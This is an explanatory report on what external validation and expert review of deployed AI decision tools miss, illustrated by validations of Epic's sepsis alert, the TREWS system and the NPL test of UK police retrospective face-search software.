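# What independent validation and expert review miss in deployed AI systems, and which audits can fill the gap

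## What validation and expert review establish, and what they leave unseen

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or inform decisions about individual people. Software estimates which hospital patients are about to deteriorate, ranks photographs that may show a suspect, and scores families, defendants and job applicants for risk or suitability. In most of these settings, a person makes the decision after seeing the output. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions, and the developer is the company, university or agency that built it.

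Developers have reasons to present their products well, so hospitals, courts and governments look to outsiders for evidence. In an external validation, people other than the developer test the system's accuracy on data that wasn't used to build it. In a methodological review, experts assess how the developer designed, built and tested the system, usually from documents, code or test results. Both can be rigorous, but they evaluate the system in general. They ordinarily don't establish what happened in a particular case, such as which photograph a detective submitted, what settings the software had that day, or whether the detective checked the result before making an arrest. Any of these details can lead to a wrongful arrest, even when the software is accurate.

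### How an external validation study works

Medicine has unusually explicit instructions for this kind of test. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, break it into five steps: obtain suitable data, compute the model's predictions, compare them with what happened, judge whether acting on the predictions would help patients, and report all of it. One of their worked examples is a formula that uses eight facts about a patient to estimate the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Its coefficients come from data on 2,188 people in a clinical trial, 135 of whom died.

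To test the formula, they used the records of 38,642 other patients from the same trial. The records already showed who had died, and analysts need to know the outcome for every person in the sample. They also need a sample that resembles the people on whom a hospital will use the model. UK Biobank, a research database, covers only people aged between 40 and 69, so a good result there leaves doubt about how well a model works for anyone younger or older. Riley and colleagues concede that most validation studies use whatever data are convenient.

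The analysts then run the model, unaltered, on every record and compare each estimate with the outcome. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank people correctly. It is usually measured by the c statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. For yes-or-no outcomes, this equals the "area under the curve" (AUROC) that many studies report. Random guessing gives a c statistic of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; the heart-attack model reached 0.81. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent die. The heart-attack model was well calibrated overall, with 1.01 deaths for every death it predicted. But it overestimated mortality among patients with a predicted risk above 20 per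 cent, and where it predicted more than 30 per cent, the real rate was roughly 5 to 30 percentage points lower. Sorting patients into ten equal groups, as is common, would have hidden much of this because nine of the groups fell below 20 per cent.

Whether such a fault matters depends on the threshold, the score above which a system reports a match, raises an alert or recommends an action. Statisticians weigh the good and bad results of acting at a threshold t with a quantity called net benefit:

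net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people in the sample, TP the number of true positives (people the model flags correctly), and FP the number of false positives (people it flags wrongly). The last factor is the weight given to each false positive. At a threshold of 10 per cent it is one ninth, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. The heart-attack model had a positive net benefit at every threshold below 44 per cent, the range in which doctors are likely to set one. Its errors at the top of the scale would seldom change treatment, since doctors would treat high and very high risks in much the same way.

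Analysts should also repeat the comparison for subgroups, such as each sex or ethnic group. For a system that reports matches, they fix a threshold and count the false positives in each group separately. This step is easy to omit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition software before 2019 without measuring demographic differences, and so for years missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

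External validation can correct a vendor's claims, and results tend to be worse on outside data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of software for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies included external validation. Where a comparison was possible, the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

A badly chosen outcome is harder to catch. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues) points out that models of reoffending often learn from re-arrests. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit about equally often, so a model can predict re-arrest well but crime poorly, and analysts who check it against arrest records will report that it works.

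### How a methodological review works

A methodological reviewer does not need to run the system. For prediction models in health care, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. One question in the 2019 version was whether every predictor would be available when the model is used. A model that surgeons consult before an operation cannot rely on measurements taken during it. Reviewers also look for data leakage, in which records used to build the model end up in the test set and make the result look better than it should. They use the answers to rate the risk of bias, meaning systematic error in the reported accuracy. Moons and colleagues add that reviews over two decades have found most published models to be of poor quality.

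Reading a system's design can expose a problem that accuracy figures would not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, one of its ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company did not detect until 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider with access to the formula could have asked for a justification earlier.

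Reviewers depend on what the developer shows them, though. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that public information about the most capable general-purpose models rarely reveals the precise test conditions or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

### A reliable method and its use in one case

Forensic science faced this gap earlier. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), separated two claims about forensic methods. Foundational validity means that empirical studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use, so the method can be reliable in principle. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method reliably in practice. PCAST matched these, in order, to two requirements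 of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony: reliable principles and methods, and their reliable application to the facts of the case.

DNA analysis shows why we need separate evidence about how a method is applied. When a sample comes from a single person, the chance that someone else has the same profile is tiny, and laboratories can estimate it from genetic databases. But technicians also mix up samples, contaminate them and misreport results. PCAST notes that the rate of such errors may be hundreds of times the rate of coincidental matches. If so, almost all the risk of a false match comes from these errors, which a study of the method's theoretical accuracy would miss.

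PCAST therefore asked for proof that the examiner can apply the method, shown by tests on samples with known answers, and proof that the examiner actually applied it in the case. For the second, other scientists must see the procedures used in the case, the results and the laboratory notes. Examiners should also show that the accuracy studies used samples relevant to the case, because a low error rate on clear fingerprints is poor support for a match to a smudged one.

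The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria and had contradicted the National Academies of Sciences by calling proficiency tests "the only way" to establish validity as applied. The second objection is only partly fair, because PCAST used those words about proving an examiner's ability and asked for the case records separately. The dispute was over how to prove each kind of validity, so it doesn't undermine the distinction between them.

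The distinction also applies to AI because an AI system's output depends on what people feed into it and how they configure it. A typical scoring program returns the same score for the same input, which removes some of the variation between human examiners. The remaining variation comes from the people who choose the input, set the threshold and read the result.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts, circulated a revised text of a possible Rule 707. A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output comes from reliable methods and "reflects a reliable application" of them to the case. One of the committee's examples was a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition program and does not know how it works. The committee did not yet recommend adopting the rule.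 By November 2026, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were moving towards shelving the project.

### From input to consequence

Suppose a hospital adopts the heart-attack model. Staff enter eight facts, including the Killip class, a grade of heart failure that a doctor assigns after examining the patient. If a value is missing, staff must decide how to handle it, and Riley and colleagues note that most existing models come with no instructions for this. The hospital has installed a particular version of the software, and a committee has set the alert to appear at a predicted risk of, say, 10 per cent. A doctor reads the alert, decides whether to trust it, and then decides whether to change the patient's treatment. Some weeks later, the record shows whether the patient survived.

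| Link in the chain | What varies from case to case | What validation analysts observe |
|---|---|---|
| Input chosen | Who selects or enters the data, its quality, gaps in it | The inputs in their own sample, seldom the ones the deployer's staff chose |
| Version and threshold set | Updates, local settings | One version, at thresholds the analysts picked |
| Output shown | Score, ranking or alert; its timing and display | The output, computed in bulk, usually without the screen |
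| Person interprets it | Trust, checking, time pressure | Nothing |
| Decision taken | Following the recommendation or departing from it | Nothing |
| Consequence recorded | Treatment, arrest or refusal, and what comes of it | The outcome that serves as the right answer, but not the system's part in it |

At the two empty links, people can undo the system's accuracy or make up for its faults. They may tend to accept its output without enough checking (automation bias), or make a decision that departs from its recommendation (an override). If doctors ignore every alert, the c statistic stays at 0.81 but no patient benefits. The net benefit figure is also based on the assumption that the hospital treats everyone above the threshold and no one below it.

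Even the links that analysts observe can change after the study. Riley and colleagues call a model "never completely validated" because its performance may change with the population and with improvements in care. General-purpose models change much faster, and Brundage and colleagues expect that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. A larger pipeline may also combine several models, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before release cannot fully show how such a pipeline will behave once people depend on it.

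### Levels of access

How much of the chain an outsider can reconstruct depends on what the developer and the deployer open up. There are roughly six levels:

- **Published report.** The outsider reads what the developer or an earlier evaluator chose to release.
- **Test interface.** The outsider submits inputs and reads the outputs, without seeing how the system produces them. Auditors call this black-box access.
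- **Code and model.** The outsider examines the source code, the training data and procedure, or the model's internal parameters.
- **Usage logs.** The outsider sees a record of each use: who used the system, when, on what input, for what stated reason and with what output.
- **Case files.** The outsider reads what the deployer holds on individual cases, from the input to the final decision.
- **Direct observation.** The outsider watches staff at work with the system and can question them.

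Debate about auditor access centres on the upper half of this list. Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished model. They liken black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to inspecting every component. They consider access stronger the closer it brings the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. An auditor with enough access to do that could still not know whether a detective ran a search on a given day, while an inspector who reads the case files may never see the code.

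Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of frontier AI companies still rely on public information and publicly available products. They want auditors to also see the developer's internal records and interview its staff. But any record of what a hospital or police force did with the product is kept elsewhere.

### Why oversight bodies seldom reach individual use

Oversight bodies are the regulators, inspectorates, courts, boards and committees responsible for checking a developer or deployer. Their mandates are often narrow. Raji and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison of a system's performance with stated expectations, and its scope does not always include downstream effects. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a privacy assessment, submitted by Google, that suggested perfect compliance during a period in which courts ruled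 against the company in several cases. Some of those cases suggested that Google had broken federal wiretapping law. Assessments of this type measure a firm against its own goals. Oversight bodies are also short of staff, and in response a 2022 US bill on algorithmic accountability proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission.

Confidentiality concerns depend on what an auditor needs to see. Trade secrecy protects the code, and under California's consumer privacy law, the risk assessment provisions do not require a business to divulge trade secrets. Companies also worry about test interfaces, which outsiders can use to extract training data or copy a model's abilities (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Case files contain diagnoses, allegations and arrests, and privacy law restricts who may read them. An auditor whose contract with the developer gives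 access to the code may have no right to see the deployer's files. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and found that every one gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, such as a right to enter premises and inspect records.

A right to inspect records is of little use if nobody kept them. PCAST could ask for laboratory notes because laboratories write them, but software saves equivalent records only if someone has configured it to. If a risk score refreshes every few minutes and overwrites the previous one, a reviewer cannot tell which score the doctor saw when making the decision.

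The number of cases also limits expert review. A computer can score all 38,642 patients in the heart-attack example very quickly, but a reviewer who spent half an hour on each file would need about ten working years. Oversight bodies therefore have to choose which cases to review. Raji and colleagues observe that where public capacity is limited, inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk.

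Complaints come from people who know that something happened to them. A defendant who does not know that software produced the first lead has no reason to ask for the search log, and a patient whom an alert system failed to flag will probably not learn that the system was in use. Some commenters on draft Rule 707 wanted a notice requirement, and the committee's redraft includes one. It would apply only to evidence that a party presents at trial, so it would not cover a search that merely pointed investigators towards someone.

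### The case for testing the system

There is still a good argument for testing. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum, because it exposes no proprietary code and lets them try situations that have not yet arisen. Auditors can use one standard procedure on many systems, keep using it after a redesign, and repeat it at low cost. They also need few personal records, because they may invent the inputs. Auditing human decision-makers in the same way is slow, and people who know they are being examined can misreport what they would normally do.

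Some faults also can't be seen in any single file. Nobody can observe one person's probability of illness, so if a patient with a predicted risk of 20 per cent stays well, that doesn't show whether the prediction was right. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes a test of the Framingham score, a measure of cardiovascular risk that the UK's health guidance body recommended at the time. Collins and Altman found that the score's estimates were systematically off and that it gave no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Someone reading consultation notes one by one would have missed this unless they also tallied predictions against outcomes, which would amount to validating the score.

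Case files don't supply an error rate either. PCAST cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That calculation assumes every mistake had come to light, but in casework the right answer is usually unknown.

Black-box audit results are faithful to how the software behaves in the version tested, on the inputs the auditor tried. They do not cover the inputs that staff choose or what staff do with the answers, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. They do accept that black-box audits have blind spots, including information that a person may need to seek a legal remedy.

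The FBI's microscopic hair comparisons have been checked through both accuracy tests and case reviews. In 2002 the bureau used DNA tests to re-examine hairs that its scientists had declared a match, and found that 11 per cent came from different people. Producing that figure required a test with known answers. A decade later the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing what examiners had said in more than 3,000 criminal cases. In more than 95 per cent of the cases where the testimony had helped to incriminate a defendant at trial, it was scientifically invalid. Reviewers found this in the case records, and measuring how well examiners match hairs would not have revealed it.

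## A sepsis alert in US hospitals: what external validation found and could not find

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but doctors often cannot detect sepsis while it is developing. To warn them, Epic Systems built the Epic Sepsis Model into its electronic records software, which 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems use. The model turns vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, Fierce Healthcare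 reported.

### The first independent test

One of those customers was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. In 2021 its researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores for 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 with records of who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7 per cent). The area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In internal documents, Epic put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83.

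Michigan Medicine had set the alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of them involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 per cent of all cases. Healthcare Innovation reported that staff would have needed 109 assessments per case if they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

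Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. This is a reasonable point about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which summarises the model's ranking across all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and 6 was the hospital's own setting.

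The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, and Epic also argued that it would likely have caught them in real use. Jercich described these patients as 7 per cent of those whom clinicians had missed, but they were 7 per cent of everyone with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 per cent of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. So roughly 870 patients went without timely treatment, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. That is still a poor result for a tool meant to find the patients doctors overlook, but it is about three times the share in the news reports, which makes Epic's argument better than it first looks.

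### What counts as sepsis

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. No single test confirms it, so analysts must choose which records count as cases and when each case began. Epic identified cases by billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases.

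The Michigan team defined sepsis by combining a federal surveillance definition with one based on diagnostic codes, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over definition and timing. The Michigan definition is closer to the one federal agencies use to judge hospitals, so it is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alert.

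Even a widely accepted definition of sepsis may place its onset too late. Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 four hours ahead could therefore pass validation and still alert doctors three hours after they would have started treatment.

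### Before anyone suspected sepsis

This timing problem led another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), to a more demanding test. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* used 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9 per cent involved sepsis. The team treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then scored the same model on the same hospital's patients three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

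| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked strong when all its predictions were counted, but these included predictions made when many patients already had sepsis and were being treated for it. On predictions made before any sign of treatment, it did no better than chance. The likely reason is that the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score and trigger an alert for a condition the doctor had already recognized.

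Part of the fall occurs because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model depended more on what clinicians had already done. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published evidence that it helped patients.

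### The same model in different hospitals

Both Michigan studies used patients from one academic medical centre. Other researchers tested the first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. It performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for this version. The lowest matches the result of Kamran and colleagues' strictest test, so differences between hospitals don't account for the whole range.

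A model's behaviour can also change within a hospital. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the increase was appropriate because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but any staffing plan based on the old alert rate was out of date.

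In 2022 Epic released a second version, which addressed several of the published criticisms and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each first adjusted it to local data. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score at which the model would flag 60 per cent of each site's sepsis cases.

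| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases beginning in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The original version, run on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also did much better when the evaluation addressed Kamran and colleagues' objection by counting only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted. This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

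But a hospital could not copy another's settings. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the cases that it catches at 14. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria during that window, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them from the accuracy figure. The share varies with local routine, and was between 10 and 20 per cent at the other sites.

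False alarms are also common. Staff at these hospitals would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Whether patients were helped

One nurse might dismiss an alert because the patient is already on antibiotics. Another might respond to an alert by calling a doctor, who orders a culture and starts treatment an hour earlier than otherwise. A validation study counts both alerts as correct if the patients have sepsis, even though only the second changed the patient's care.

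The 2021 Michigan study could not distinguish such cases because, as Kamran and colleagues note, it excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff. This was a good way to measure accuracy, since clinicians can't change a patient's course in response to an alert they never see. But it also left the researchers with no responses to study. They could compare the time of a score with the time of the antibiotics, and show that the model would have given clinicians little new information. They could not determine whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment, or whether frequent false alarms would have led staff to ignore it.

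Wong and colleagues likewise say their study was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts examined clinical results in real use. One, a trial in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without an alert. With the alert, 68 per cent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent without it.

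Evidence on Epic's original model is mixed. The company pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Both findings could be right, since an alert sent to a dedicated team may have effects that an ignored pop-up does not. Even a model with mediocre accuracy could help if its alerts reached the right person at the right moment, so a low AUROC alone does not prove that patients gained nothing.

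### TREWS and the speed of response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, comes closer to answering the question because it records what clinicians do after an alert. It prompts them to enter an evaluation on its own page. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of data from five hospitals, where TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of the alerts, and did so within an hour for 53 per cent, so most alerts reached someone who considered them. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated, but that percentage is not an independent measure of accuracy because they had just seen the alerts they were judging.

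Adams and colleagues (2022) used such records to compare sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was confirmed later or never. Patients in the first group were less likely to die in hospital, after adjustment for how ill they were on arrival. The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, although Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls it a trial that showed reduced mortality.

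Confounding is therefore a serious problem. A confounder affects both the response and the outcome, so outcomes differ between the groups for a reason other than the response. Clinicians on a well-staffed ward may answer alerts quickly and also notice bleeding sooner. Clinicians may take longer to confirm sepsis in patients with unusual symptoms, who might have died more often even with a fast response. Confounding can also make fast responses look less helpful than they are, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Analysts can adjust for recorded measures of illness, but hospital records seldom show how busy the ward was or how confusing the patient's symptoms were.

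There was also no comparison group without the system. Every patient compared had an alert, so even without confounding, the result would show the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS, but not how many of the same patients would have done as well under ordinary care. Hospitals could find out by randomly showing alerts for some patients or wards and withholding them for others, as researchers have done with risk scores in courts. TREWS still offers evidence about how people respond to alerts, which the validations of Epic's model lack. The hospitals obtained this evidence by building a record of each response into the tool.

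### How a successful alert becomes a false alarm

Once clinicians act on alerts, the outcomes in the hospital's records depend partly on the model. Doctors who treat an infection early may prevent the organ damage that defines sepsis. If they do, the patient never meets the criteria, and the analysts count the alert as a false alarm.

Analysts can also count a false alarm as correct. Under the Sepsis-3 method that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. An alert may prompt staff to do this for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection. The record then shows both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, so the patient is counted as having sepsis.

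In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop sepsis if nobody acts on the alerts. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Early treatment might prevent sepsis in 30 of the 60. Separately, staff might give antibiotics to 30 flagged patients who have organ dysfunction but no infection, and those patients would then wrongly count as sepsis cases.

| What clinicians do after the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Recorded cases with an alert | Sensitivity (cases flagged) | Alerts counted as correct |
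|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30% |
| Prevent 30 cases | 70 | 30 | 43% | 15% |
| Treat 30 patients without infection | 130 | 90 | 69% | 45% |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30% |

Preventing 30 cases halves the share of alerts that seem correct, and giving 30 people antibiotics they didn't need raises it by half. If both happen, the figures are the same as if staff had ignored every alert. These numbers are invented, and real effects would rarely cancel exactly, but a hospital that retrained or replaced its model based on such figures could discard a useful alert or keep a harmful one.

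Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the new alerts may have prompted the orders that define a case, and so inflated the model's accuracy. They point out that sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels, and that staff followed the same routine as before, with only the source of the alert changed. The stable rates are less reassuring than they seem, because the sepsis rate is also unchanged in the last row of the example. The comparison between versions is also uneven. During the study the new model sent alerts to staff while the old one ran silently, so only the new model could influence the outcomes used to grade it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two, which is large. Running both silently would have ruled out this influence, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

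To tell the rows of the table apart, reviewers would have to read individual charts and check whether laboratory results later confirmed an infection and whether treatment began because of the alert. Even then, they could only estimate what would have happened to a particular patient without the alert.

### Checks by hospitals and the regulator

Since accuracy depends so much on the site, Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, but many hospitals do not. Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey and published the results in January 2025. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that provided their records software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. Of the hospitals using models, 61 per cent had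 tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Healthcare Dive noted that hospitals with high operating margins, those that built their own models and those belonging to a larger system were more likely to report such tests.

These figures come from hospitals' own survey answers, and a yes could mean either a single test before installation or monthly monitoring. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in their records software in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023.

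Wong and colleagues tested the newer version of Epic's model with the threshold set to flag 60 per cent of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 13 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University. Local figures like these help a hospital estimate how many staff it needs to respond to alerts. To learn whether those responses help patients, the hospital would also have to record who saw each alert and what they did, as the hospitals using TREWS did.

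Federal regulators have mostly focused on devices before they go on sale. The Michigan researchers said sepsis models had spread without outside testing because federal regulation was loose and models were easy to add to records software. Mirugwe reports that 96.4 per cent of the AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does review as medical devices came to market without clinical trial evidence, through a route for products similar to ones already on sale. Of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, 60 were later recalled, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. In September 2025 the FDA asked hospitals, developers and the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes in accuracy after installation.

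## Face searches of the UK Police National Database: a laboratory test followed by an inspection

When police in the UK have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people detained at police stations. The photographs are in the Police National Database, which combines records from all 43 forces in England and Wales with those of other agencies. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it starts from an existing picture, whereas live facial recognition uses cameras to scan people as they walk past. Forces ran 3,360 retrospective searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, upgraded the software in 2021, and forces ran 85,000 searches in 2022. They now run about 25,000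 a month.

A search begins with a probe image, usually a still from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. Software made by Cognitec scores how similar the probe is to each custody photograph and returns a list of the best candidates above a threshold. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and should look for other evidence before acting. The simplest of many possible failures is that the suspect has no custody photograph, in which case anyone the software returns is a false positive.

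Researchers had tested Epic's sepsis model repeatedly without examining what staff did with its alerts. A laboratory measured the accuracy of the police face-search software, and inspectors later looked at how officers used it.

### The laboratory test

In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to run the test. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), NPL used pictures of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets under 18. NPL searched for the volunteers among roughly 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people.

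The software ranked the volunteer's photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where it was in the database. But with no threshold, the software also returns candidates when the right person is absent. So NPL ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out, and counted how often any candidate scored above a given threshold.

| Threshold | Right person returned, if in the database | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
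|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

Press reports of the test quoted false positive rates of 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. Those rates apply only at a threshold of 0.80 and come from a small group of volunteers, 111 of whom were Black. The standard error on the 5.5 per cent is 1.5 points, so the true rate for similar photographs is plausibly between about 2.5 and 8.5 per cent. Even so, the difference between Black and white volunteers is far too large to be due to chance.

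Raising the threshold does not remove every difference between groups. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 87 per cent of the Black volunteers.

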